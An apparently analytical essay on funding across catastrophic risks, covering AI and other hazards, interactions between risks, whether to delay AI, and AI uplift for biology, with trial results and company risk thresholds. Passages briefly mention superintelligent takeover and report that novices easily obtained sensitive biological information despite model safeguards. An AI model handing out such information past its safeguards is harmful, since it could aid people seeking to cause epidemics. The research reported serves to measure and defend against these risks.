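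In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 180 times as much to work on AI as to work on all hazards other than AI and biology. If that fund were the only donor, the split would imply that AI work was 180 times as productive. An area's productivity depends on the size of the risk and on the share of it that doubling the budget would remove. By Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is about 32 times as large as the combined risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural hazards. For AI work to be 180 times as productive, doubling the budget would therefore have to remove more than five times as large a share of AI risk as of the other risks. Using the superforecasters' estimates for extinction from nuclear weapons and natural disasters, the share would have to be 37 times as large.

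Even by Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is less than twice the risk from everything outside AI and biology if the comparison includes less definite dangers. He allowed 1 in 30 for risks that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Emergency food or refuges might help against some of these dangers, though nobody can say how many.

If other donors already spend X on AI and Y on the other hazards, the benefit is a ln(x + X) + b ln(y + Y), and the fund should try to make total spending, rather than its own grants, proportional to a and b. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025, and private donors were giving about $47 million a year to nuclear work before 2021. Adding the fund's own grants brings the totals to roughly $380 million and $47 million, so the implied ratio of productivity falls from 180 to about 8, not far from the ratio of five in the forecasts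 of extinction. If climate philanthropy counts as well, at $9 billion, the fund need only believe that spending on AI is about one twenty-fourth as productive as spending on the other hazards together.

A lopsided fund can be reasonable if other donors cover the rest. This defence works well for climate change but badly for small areas. If all other donors together spent $5 million on some form of emergency preparation, the implied ratio for that area would still be about 76. The defence also fails if other donors leave, as MacArthur did, and nobody changes their funding in response.

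Real returns are not exactly logarithmic. A research group may achieve nothing until it can pay two or three people, and a fund's staff need time to learn about an area before they can choose grants well. In the discussion of Todd's post, one participant gave this as a reason for Open Philanthropy to avoid small grants in areas it did not already cover, and thought medium-sized donors could specialise in them. Under the model, then, not every fund has to support every hazard, but somebody does have to look at the total funding for each hazard.

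### Skills and recruits

Testing whether a language model is deceiving its users requires knowing how to train such models and examine their inner workings. Courses on risk analysis or disaster policy don't teach this, so the AI safety field has built its own training. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. It also supports BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had enrolled more than 4,500 students and professionals by October 2025. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to found an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision took 12 days from the first conversation, and a funder that also had to learn about other risks, such as volcanic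 eruptions, would probably have taken longer.

The need for skill justifies specialist researchers and training, but not separate institutions or funders. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, employed AI specialists alongside specialists in other subjects. The argument is also weaker for AI policy, because much of that work is law, diplomacy and persuasion, which nuclear and biological policy need too.

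A separate field can also recruit people who dislike the philosophy behind the general one. Todd found in early 2024 that talking directly about AI safety brought in more people than talking about effective altruism, and some organisers had changed their approach as a result. An engineer who accepts the AI experts' 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 has enough reason to act without any view about the distant future, and so does a politician who cares mainly about national security. The reader of Todd's post who wanted to separate the hazards thought separation would also bring the smaller causes more relevant attention.

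A separate name doesn't protect AI safety from hostility, though. Todd's contacts feared that public opinion was turning against it too, with opponents calling it science fiction or too close to the AI companies. Recruiting people for one cause also has a drawback. Somebody who joins because of AI, trains in AI and works only with other AI researchers has little reason to ask whether the ranking of hazards has changed, while the general field had at least some people whose job was to ask that.

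### Specialists and generalists in science

Philosophers and economists have studied the same choice in science as a whole. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods. Suppose 100 researchers want to solve a problem and all agree that method A is more promising than method B. If all 100 work on A, the chance of success is 65%. If 50 work on each, A has a 60% chance and B has a 20% chance, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%, which is better than if everyone had chosen A. Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this split, because a scientist who joins the less popular method has fewer rivals for the credit.

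Kitcher's argument is a reason for researchers not to all choose the hazard they rank first, since the best problem for the first researcher may not be the best for the thousandth. His mechanism also depends on rewards for working on less popular hazards, which a young researcher won't find if nearly all the grants and junior jobs are in AI. The argument applies more closely within AI safety, where several methods compete to solve one problem and any of them might succeed. Success against one hazard leaves the others in place, so neglecting a hazard does more harm than neglecting a rival method.

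The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In his model, people respond by studying longer or specialising more, and then need teams to do what one person could once do alone. Jones tested six predictions of the model on data about individual inventors in a 2005 working paper of the same title, and found support for all of them.

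As AI safety's literature grows, fewer people will be able to master both it and another hazard. But in Jones's account, people with narrower expertise are less able to innovate on their own, so they depend on collaborators with different knowledge. Specialisation works in his model because teams combine what their members know. AI and nuclear specialists who never form a team would be less able to innovate alone and wouldn't benefit from each other's knowledge.

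The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation and were far ahead in some subfields. When their results reached the West around 1990, Western mathematicians in those subfields suddenly had much more to learn, while other subfields changed little. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, found that teams grew more in the subfields with many Soviet results, and that scholars there became more specialised, as Jones's theory predicts.

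In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used the same event, the Soviet collapse, to compare the output of specialists and generalists. They followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse, and generalists were the tenth of authors whose papers were spread most widely across subfields. The fast-moving group was made up of mathematicians who had mostly worked in the areas where Soviet research was strongest. The main measure of output counted each paper as one, plus one for every later citation.

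After the Soviet collapse, specialists' output relative to that of generalists fell by 22% in the slower areas. In the faster areas it rose by about 43%, which left it 83% higher than if it had fallen as it did in the slower areas. The pattern held for highly cited papers. It also held in Japan, where no Soviet mathematicians are known to have settled, so competition from immigrants does not explain it.

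Much of the gap came from generalists doing worse. Generalists in fast areas produced 37% less than those in slow ones, while specialists in fast areas produced 16% more than those in slow ones. Specialists also became more popular as collaborators in fast areas. Teodoridis and colleagues think generalists lost partly because they struggled to keep up and partly because collaborators, attention and other scarce resources went to specialists.

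AI safety is a fast-moving field, so the study supports the view that its technical work favours specialists. The study gives less support to specialising in slower subjects such as arms control or food storage. Its generalists also covered a much narrower range of subjects than people who study several catastrophes. A mathematician who divided papers equally between two branches of pure mathematics would score 0.29 on the study's index of breadth, right at the threshold for a generalist. But that mathematician would have far more in common with a specialist in either branch than a virologist has with an AI engineer.

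Teodoridis and colleagues make no strong claims beyond their setting, and note that specialists may lose their advantage when a discovery overturns the foundations of a field. Early theoretical work in AI safety has already given way to experiments on language models. Citations measure how useful a paper is to other researchers, which may have little to do with how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. The study also compares how well individuals did within mathematics, but a field could be full of successful specialists and still have nobody working on a question that falls between their specialties.

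## How does one catastrophic risk change another?

One hazard can trigger another, or strike a society that another has already weakened. A condition such as war can make several hazards more dangerous at once, and measures against one hazard can raise or lower the risk from another. Specialists have trouble accounting for these interactions because they usually treat the hazards they don't work on as fixed. Many of the interactions are probably too weak to change anyone's priorities, but a few decisions about one hazard, including how fast to develop AI, depend on estimates of the others.

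### Four kinds of interaction

In the simplest interaction, one disaster triggers another. ALLFED's *Systemic cascading and compound risks* gives the example of an earthquake that sets off a tsunami. On a global scale, *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) mentions a terrorist who explodes a stolen nuclear bomb and leads the United States or Russia to believe that the other has attacked. Specialists can handle many triggers without much contact with each other. For example, a tsunami researcher who needs to know how often large earthquakes happen can look it up in a seismologist's paper.

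A risk factor can make several catastrophes more likely at once. AI may be a risk factor as well as a hazard, and in 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen examined whether current and near-term systems could act as risk factors. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists the other dangers they considered as nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, climate change, natural hazards and a future AI with the wrong goals. Today's AI could therefore make future AI more dangerous. Chin thinks researchers often neglect such second-order effects. For example, if automation caused mass unemployment, the resulting political instability might do more damage than the unemployment.

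The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken institutions until they fail under a shock they could once have absorbed. If that shock were a war or a pandemic, a list of catastrophes by immediate cause would leave out AI.

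Two hazards can also damage the same weak system. Suppose a country has eight months of food stored. It can survive a failed harvest that leaves it six months short, or a pandemic that stops imports and leaves it four months short. If both happen in the same year, it has no food for two months. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes a scheme that makes such overlaps easier to find. It sorts scenarios by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and why prevention or mitigation fails. Volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars are studied by different specialists, but both can ruin harvests, so the scheme groups them together.

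Sometimes two hazards partly cancel out. Baum and colleagues point out that a nuclear winter during a period of intense global warming would leave the average temperature closer to normal.

A response to one hazard can worsen or relieve another. Nuclear power stations reduce greenhouse gas emissions but can help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Food stockpiles and refuges would be useful in many catastrophes.

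Real disasters often combine several of these interactions. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) try to connect research on worst-case outcomes with research on systemic risk, which arises from how a system's parts depend on one another. Chin draws on a related idea, Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex, tightly linked system, small failures can combine into a disaster even when every part works as designed. It may then be impossible to say which hazard caused the disaster, and a funder with one budget per hazard would not know which budget should have paid to prevent it.

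### The double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues worked through one interaction in detail. It begins with stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering in which people release fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the surface. This might cost only several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so people have to keep replacing them. If the injections stop after greenhouse gases have continued to build up, the surface warms in climate models by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate at the time of the study, until it is as warm as it would have been without geoengineering.

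Everyone would have a strong reason to keep the aerosol injections going, so Baum and colleagues asked what could stop them anyway. Their answer was a collapse so severe that nobody has the means to continue. If a broad coalition of countries ran the programme, neither the Second World War nor the First World War together with the 1918 influenza would have been severe enough to stop it, because the United States and other industrial countries kept their technology. A worse pandemic or a large nuclear war might stop it.

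In Baum and colleagues' main scenario, a pandemic kills much of humanity and ends trade between regions. Most survivors live in isolated farming communities. Yields fall as fertiliser and fuel run out, but people fed themselves by hand labour for most of history and could probably do so again. Rapid warming makes this much harder. The right crop for a region might change every few years, and farmers would have no climate forecasts and might lack the right seeds. If the first catastrophe was a nuclear war, soot would sharply cool the planet before the rapid warming began. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they called their account crude and accepted that the survivors might adapt and rebuild.

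They then derived a rule for deciding whether to use geoengineering at all. In a simplified form, geoengineering lowers the chance that civilisation ends for good if

c > d × q

where c is the chance that climate change alone would end it, d is the chance of a collapse that stops the injections, and q is how much the sudden warming adds to the chance that survivors of the collapse never recover. The rule assumes that geoengineering would work well as long as it continued.

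We can use Ord's estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000 over a century, for c, and the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 for d, assuming that any such catastrophe would stop the injections. Geoengineering then does more harm than good if q is above 2.5 percentage points. Baum and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, Martin Hellman's 1% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. That comes to about 63% over a century and lowers the threshold for q to below 0.2 points, but nobody knows q nearly that precisely.

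A climate scientist who compared a world with geoengineering to one without it, and assumed that no other disaster would happen, would leave out d and q. A nuclear specialist estimating the damage from a war would have no reason to ask whether the survivors depended on a fleet of particle injectors. Baum argued in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* that people can answer the question only if they study the catastrophes together.

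The interaction also suggests precautions that neither specialist would look for. Several regions could each keep the ability to continue the injections, or the programme could use fewer particles and accept less cooling. Cutting emissions would help in every version of the scenario, because less greenhouse gas means less sudden warming.

Researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable such a sudden warming would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*. Baum and colleagues also left open whether a cooler world would better withstand wars and pandemics. If it would, the case against geoengineering would be weaker, because geoengineering would reduce d.

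### Who gets credit for preventing a war?

An example with invented numbers shows how budgeting for each risk separately can hide an interaction between them. Suppose the chance of war between great powers this century is 20%. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% without such a war and 18% with one, perhaps because governments at war rush AI systems into use and stop cooperating on safety. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18%, or 10%. The table compares a peace programme that halves the chance of war with an AI safety programme that cuts the risk from AI by a tenth whether or not there is a war.

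| Programme | AI catastrophe without war | AI catastrophe with war | Total AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% × 8% = 6.4% | 20% × 18% = 3.6% | 10% |
| Peace | 90% × 8% = 7.2% | 10% × 18% = 1.8% | 9% |
| AI safety | 80% × 7.2% = 5.8% | 20% × 16.2% = 3.2% | 9% |
| Both | 90% × 7.2% = 6.5% | 10% × 16.2% = 1.6% | 8.1% |

The peace programme reduces AI risk by one percentage point, as much as the AI safety programme does. But an AI fund's staff judge grants by whether they make AI systems safer, and preventing a war changes neither the 8% nor the 18%. A nuclear fund's staff judge grants by the harm that nuclear war itself would do. If Ord's figure of 0.1% for nuclear war came entirely from wars between great powers, halving the chance of such wars would reduce that risk by 0.05 points. The reduction in AI risk is twenty times as large, and neither fund would count it. If both funds learned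 about the interaction, they might overcount instead, with each claiming one point although the two programmes together reduce AI risk by only 1.9 points.

The peace programme reduces AI risk by the fall in the chance of war multiplied by the gap between 18% and 8%. If that gap were one percentage point instead of ten, the reduction would be only 0.1 points.

The war must also cause the gap. Governments that distrust each other may be more likely both to fight and to race to build AI. AI would then be more dangerous in worlds with a war even if the war itself made no difference, and preventing the war without reducing the distrust would achieve less than the table implies. Ord draws a similar distinction in a later update to his book. Climate policy has lowered the risk from climate change, whereas better evidence on how strongly the climate responds to emissions has only shown that the risk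 was lower than people feared.

Ord took the idea of measuring risk factors from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord similarly asks how far total existential risk would fall if a risk factor disappeared. If removing great-power war would cut AI risk from 10% to 8%, for example, war accounts for two of the ten percentage points. He guesses that great-power war might account for as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He puts the total at about one in six, so a tenth of it would be well over one percentage point, more than his estimates for nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards combined.

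That guess is not based on a model, but it implies that forecasts of AI risk should change with news about war. Ord wrote in his update that the chance of a nuclear war starting had risen since he wrote the book. If the chance of war in the example rose from 20% to 30%, AI risk would rise from 10% to 11% without any change in AI.

### How risks add up

Even when two hazards don't affect each other, their combined risk is less than the sum of their separate risks, because humanity can be destroyed only once. Ord set out the consequences in *The Precipice*. He estimates the risk at 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.967, or 87%, so the combined risk is 13.0% rather than 13.3%. Eliminating the pandemic risk would reduce the total by 3.0 points rather than 3.3, because AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway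 in a tenth of the cases where a pandemic would have.

Correlation can matter far more. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and an engineered pandemic has a 3.3% chance. If a pandemic would do so only in worlds where AI was going to as well, the total risk is 10%, and eliminating pandemics alone doesn't reduce it. If the two could never happen in the same world, the total is 13.3%, and eliminating pandemics reduces it by 3.3 points. The true reduction is probably much nearer to 3.3 points than to zero, but some positive correlation is likely, since a badly governed world would handle both dangers badly.

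When risks are independent, reducing the largest one is worth more than it seems. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an extreme example. Humanity faces two catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. A donor can raise the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. The first option is better, even though the second looks much better, because it gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

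Elga and colleagues tested whether people understand this. In their first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. They were told the chance of disaster from each risk and how far spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. They spread the money more evenly than was optimal, and paid too little attention to which risks humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce total existential risk, instead of a list of projects with a figure for each. A funder with separate budgets for AI, biology and nuclear risk normally sees a list of projects.

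This result matters little in practice, though. In an online discussion, a reader who thought humanity was almost certain to avoid extinction in the near term objected that the effect almost vanishes when risks are small. Elga agreed that it is modest when every risk is below 10%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, slightly raising the first chance is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. Ord makes the same point in an appendix. The experiment also assumed that risks were independent, so it could not test how well people handle interactions between them.

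Ord proposes that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, each risk should get a share of the world's resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that he does not prove this rule, and that the article he seems to have taken it from offers it only as a conjecture. The rule does hold if returns are logarithmic and every doubling of a budget removes the same fraction of any risk. The critique also argues that some risks are clearly easier to reduce than others, and that biological risk, which scientists understand well, may be easier to reduce than AI risk.

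Interactions also complicate the rule. In the war example, AI contributes ten points to total risk and war contributes two, but war's two points are already included in AI's ten. Dividing money in proportion to both figures counts those two points twice, while dividing it by hazard alone gives war prevention no money for its effect on AI risk. The only way to avoid both problems is to compare how much each programme would change total risk.

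The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that longtermists often forget the other dangers humanity will still face after it avoids one catastrophe. He uses this to question how much avoiding that catastrophe is worth. If the remaining risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries after avoiding an AI catastrophe, compared with about 99 if it stays at 1%. By this measure, preventing the AI catastrophe is worth roughly 25 times as much in the safer world. People who value AI safety for the sake of the distant future therefore have a reason to care whether other people reduce the remaining risks, unless they expect AI to do it.

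### When is it worth delaying AI?

One argument about how fast AI should arrive starts from the possibility that a successful superintelligence would end most other catastrophic risks. Each year without it would then expose humanity to dangers it could have removed. But an extra year also gives researchers more time to make the transition to superintelligence safe, so the right pace depends on which effect is larger.

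Let p be the chance that the transition would end in an existential catastrophe if it happened now, and let s be how much one more year of safety work would reduce that chance. Let r be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from everything else. Without a delay, humanity survives with probability 1 − p. With a one-year delay, it must first survive the year and then a safer transition, so the probability is (1 − r)(1 − p + s). The delay is worthwhile if the second figure is larger, which happens when

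r < s / (1 − p + s)

McAleese guesses that the risk of catastrophe from AI was about 50% in 2022 and that each year of research would reduce it by about one percentage point. He derives a yearly background risk of 0.003% from Ord's estimates for nuclear war, natural pandemics, environmental damage and natural hazards. Delaying AI by a year would then raise the chance of survival from 50% to almost 51%. If the background risk were 3% a year, the same delay would lower the chance of survival to 49.5%.

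| AI risk if the transition came now | Reduction from one more year | Delay is worthwhile if yearly background risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1 point | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.01 points | 0.011% |

McAleese puts the threshold for his own case at about 1% because he compares the yearly background risk directly with the yearly reduction in AI risk. The formula gives nearly 2% because, if AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity anyway, a catastrophe during the year of waiting does only half as much expected damage as it would if the transition were certain to go well.

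On his numbers, the background risk is hundreds of times too small to justify hurrying, whichever threshold one uses. But the 0.003% excludes engineered pandemics and other dangers from new technology, which Ord thinks are far more serious. McAleese puts their combined risk at about 8% over the century, which, spread evenly, raises the background risk to about 0.09% a year. Delay is still clearly worthwhile if a year of safety work reduces AI risk by a full percentage point. If it reduces the risk by only a tenth of a point, and AI risk is now 10%, the threshold is 0.11% and the choice is nearly even. Doubling Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics would then raise the background risk to 0.12% and make delay harmful.

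In that case, a biologist's estimate would determine the answer to a question about AI. An AI safety researcher may be well placed to judge p and s, but has no special knowledge of r.

Assuming that technological dangers are spread evenly over the century is a simplification, because a new biological technology, like AI, might bring most of its danger around the time people first develop it. McAleese considers building superintelligence first, so that it can help people through the later transitions. He objects that hurrying would leave less time to make the AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments could slow risky biology as well as AI, they could delay AI without accumulating as much danger from pathogens. This would take a lot of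 international cooperation, and McAleese notes that war or severe climate change could make that much harder.

The formula makes one assumption that favours moving quickly and another that favours delay. The first is that a successful AI transition ends all the other risks. If it ended only half of them, waiting would add half as much risk and the threshold for r would roughly double, which makes delay look better. The second is that AI becomes safer with each year of waiting. McAleese warns that cheaper computer hardware could let many more organisations build superintelligence, including some without safety teams. If that increased the danger of the transition by more than the extra research reduced it, s would be negative, and no level of background risk would justify waiting.

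The formula compares the present with one year later, so the best total delay may be longer or shorter. Suppose the AI risk, p, starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, while the background risk is 1.25% a year. Each year of delay raises the chance of survival for about 30 years, until AI risk has fallen to 20%. After that, each extra year lowers it. With McAleese's background risk of 0.003%, delay would keep raising the chance of survival until researchers had removed nearly all the AI risk.

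### Are the interactions strong enough to matter?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it should change anyone's priorities. Each of the eight hazards in the 2008 Oxford survey might affect any of the other seven, which makes 56 possible effects before counting combinations of three. Most are probably negligible. An asteroid strike, for example, would certainly disrupt AI research, but such strikes are so rare that nobody needs to plan for the combination.

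For other pairs, even the direction of the effect is unknown. Baum and colleagues found that some researchers expected geoengineering to raise greenhouse gas emissions by making people worry less about warming, while others expected it to alarm people into cutting emissions. Baum and colleagues also thought that emissions cuts might weaken economies and leave societies more vulnerable to other shocks, but expected the cuts to reduce risk on balance.

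The effect of one risk on another may also be small compared with the uncertainty about each risk alone, but this matters less when choosing between two ways of reducing the same risk. AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', a much larger difference than an interaction that changes the figure by a tenth. But if every AI probability in the war example were a tenth as large, the peace programme and the AI safety programme would each reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of one, and they would still be equally good. That comparison depends on how much war multiplies AI risk and on what each programme costs.

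The sceptic has a better argument based on cost. No philanthropist knows how to halve the chance of great-power war. If $100 million reduced it from 20% to 19.9%, AI risk would fall by 0.01 percentage points, and an AI safety programme with the same budget would only have to cut AI risk by one part in a thousand to match that. Donors can't say with much confidence what $100 million achieves in either field, but diplomats and armies influence the chance of war far more than private money can. A large interaction between the two risks may therefore change what a government should do without changing which grant is best for a foundation.

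The sceptic is probably right about most pairs of risks. A specialist can reasonably ignore an interaction unless it could plausibly reverse a decision. For example, the risk of collapse could change whether to use geoengineering, and the risk of engineered pandemics could change how fast to develop AI. There is now some evidence on how strongly AI interacts with biology, nuclear command and climate-driven instability, and on who is studying these links.

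## Is the overlap of AI and biology neglected?

AI safety took over the study of how AI could worsen biological risk when the field split. Funders, AI companies and government institutes pay people to find out whether AI models could help somebody cause an epidemic. Most of this work is about the models themselves. Detecting an outbreak early and limiting its damage depend on laboratories, hospitals and public budgets that AI safety has little influence over. There are some signs that this outbreak work lags behind the work on models.

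### Chatbots, biological models and defences

The better-known worry is that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Making one takes practical skill, and a chatbot could partly replace an experienced colleague by explaining procedures and working out why a step failed. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from AI beyond what other sources, such as a search engine, would have given them.

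A chatbot might let many more people do what experts can already do, but experts themselves might gain more from specialised biological models, which might let a few of them do something new. These models learn from genetic sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text, and predict how a change to a molecule will affect what it does. Medical researchers use such predictions to avoid experiments that would probably fail. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists among its concerns that AI might predict how easily a pathogen spreads and how ill it makes people.

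The distinction is becoming less clear, because general AI systems can now operate specialised models and laboratory equipment. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes tests that combine biology with programming, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. One of OpenAI's smaller 2025 models wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA in a real laboratory.

The same abilities can help defenders. Harvard's Belfer Center wants the US government to use AI to look for early signs of outbreaks in clinical records, wastewater and air samples, and to check orders for synthetic DNA before manufacturers fill them. In a test of defensive planning, Anthropic gave five biologists, each paired with somebody skilled in using language models, 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist.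 Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is good news for defence, but a model that makes up for missing expertise in one kind of biology might do so in others.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Language models do very well on written tests of virology. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write a test of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22%. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 56% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

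These scores attracted attention partly because of a forecast. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Coefficient Giving notes that leading models gained some of those abilities only months after the survey.

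Researchers have used controlled trials to test whether a high score translates into help for a real person. Some participants use AI and the rest have only the internet. OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published an early trial of attack planning in 2024, and three more trials followed in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) had novices write plans, which experts then graded.

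| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Those of summer 2023 | Planning | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 100 people | GPT-4 | Planning | At most a slight gain, possibly chance |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Those of June to August 2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Those of 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | Written and coding problems | AI users 4.16 times as accurate |
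| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 novices | An unnamed model before its release | Planning | No material gain |

The laboratory trial is the most informative, because earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues gave people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written procedures. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. Some participants, chosen at random, could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with their safety filters switched off.

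Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

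So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect on novices, but the effect of late-2026 models could be different.

Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift, because their participants did no physical lab work. With up to 13 hours for the hardest problems, novices using AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

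Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, set a stricter test. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who used AI to improve an existing plan. Biology did not qualify; only radiological weapons did. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

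The trials suggest that AI gives novices much more knowledge than practical skill. This explains why virology scores can keep rising while laboratory results hardly improve. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus, but that is not enough if the user can't follow the guidance.

### How forecasters took the news

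Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median guess was that 27% of AI users would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, while the true figure was 5%. The virologists overestimated AI the most, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. This is a reason not to assume that AI researchers exaggerate biological danger and that biologists would correct them.

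The forecasters could then revise their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That starting figure of 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the fivefold forecast. AI had already beaten most virologists on the troubleshooting test when this group made its first estimates. If people believed that such abilities raised the risk to 1.5%, the new estimates should have been much closer to that, especially since the new question covered more kinds of outbreak. The two surveys had different participants, and the models may have met only some of the earlier survey's conditions. But people may also react more strongly to an imagined AI breakthrough than to one that has happened.

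Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of AI users succeed and 5% of the others do. Such a result would roughly double the forecasters' median risk estimate, to 0.7%. So a fivefold gain in the laboratory worried this group less than a set of abilities that included a high test score had worried the earlier group. The earlier group's estimate of a fivefold rise in risk is therefore best read as an early guess that later evidence has weakened.

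### What companies report about current models

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological risk. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without a person. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. Its higher one, CB-2, covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

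The lower thresholds no longer separate new models from their predecessors. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI told reporters in June 2025 that it expected o3's successors to reach the High level. GPT-5 reached it later that summer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, places Astra at the High level as a precaution. The model passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. On the fourth, which asks for corrections to published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% needed to place in the top fifth of experts.

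These scores are hard to interpret because newer models refuse more questions. Astra scored 63% on one test, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model.

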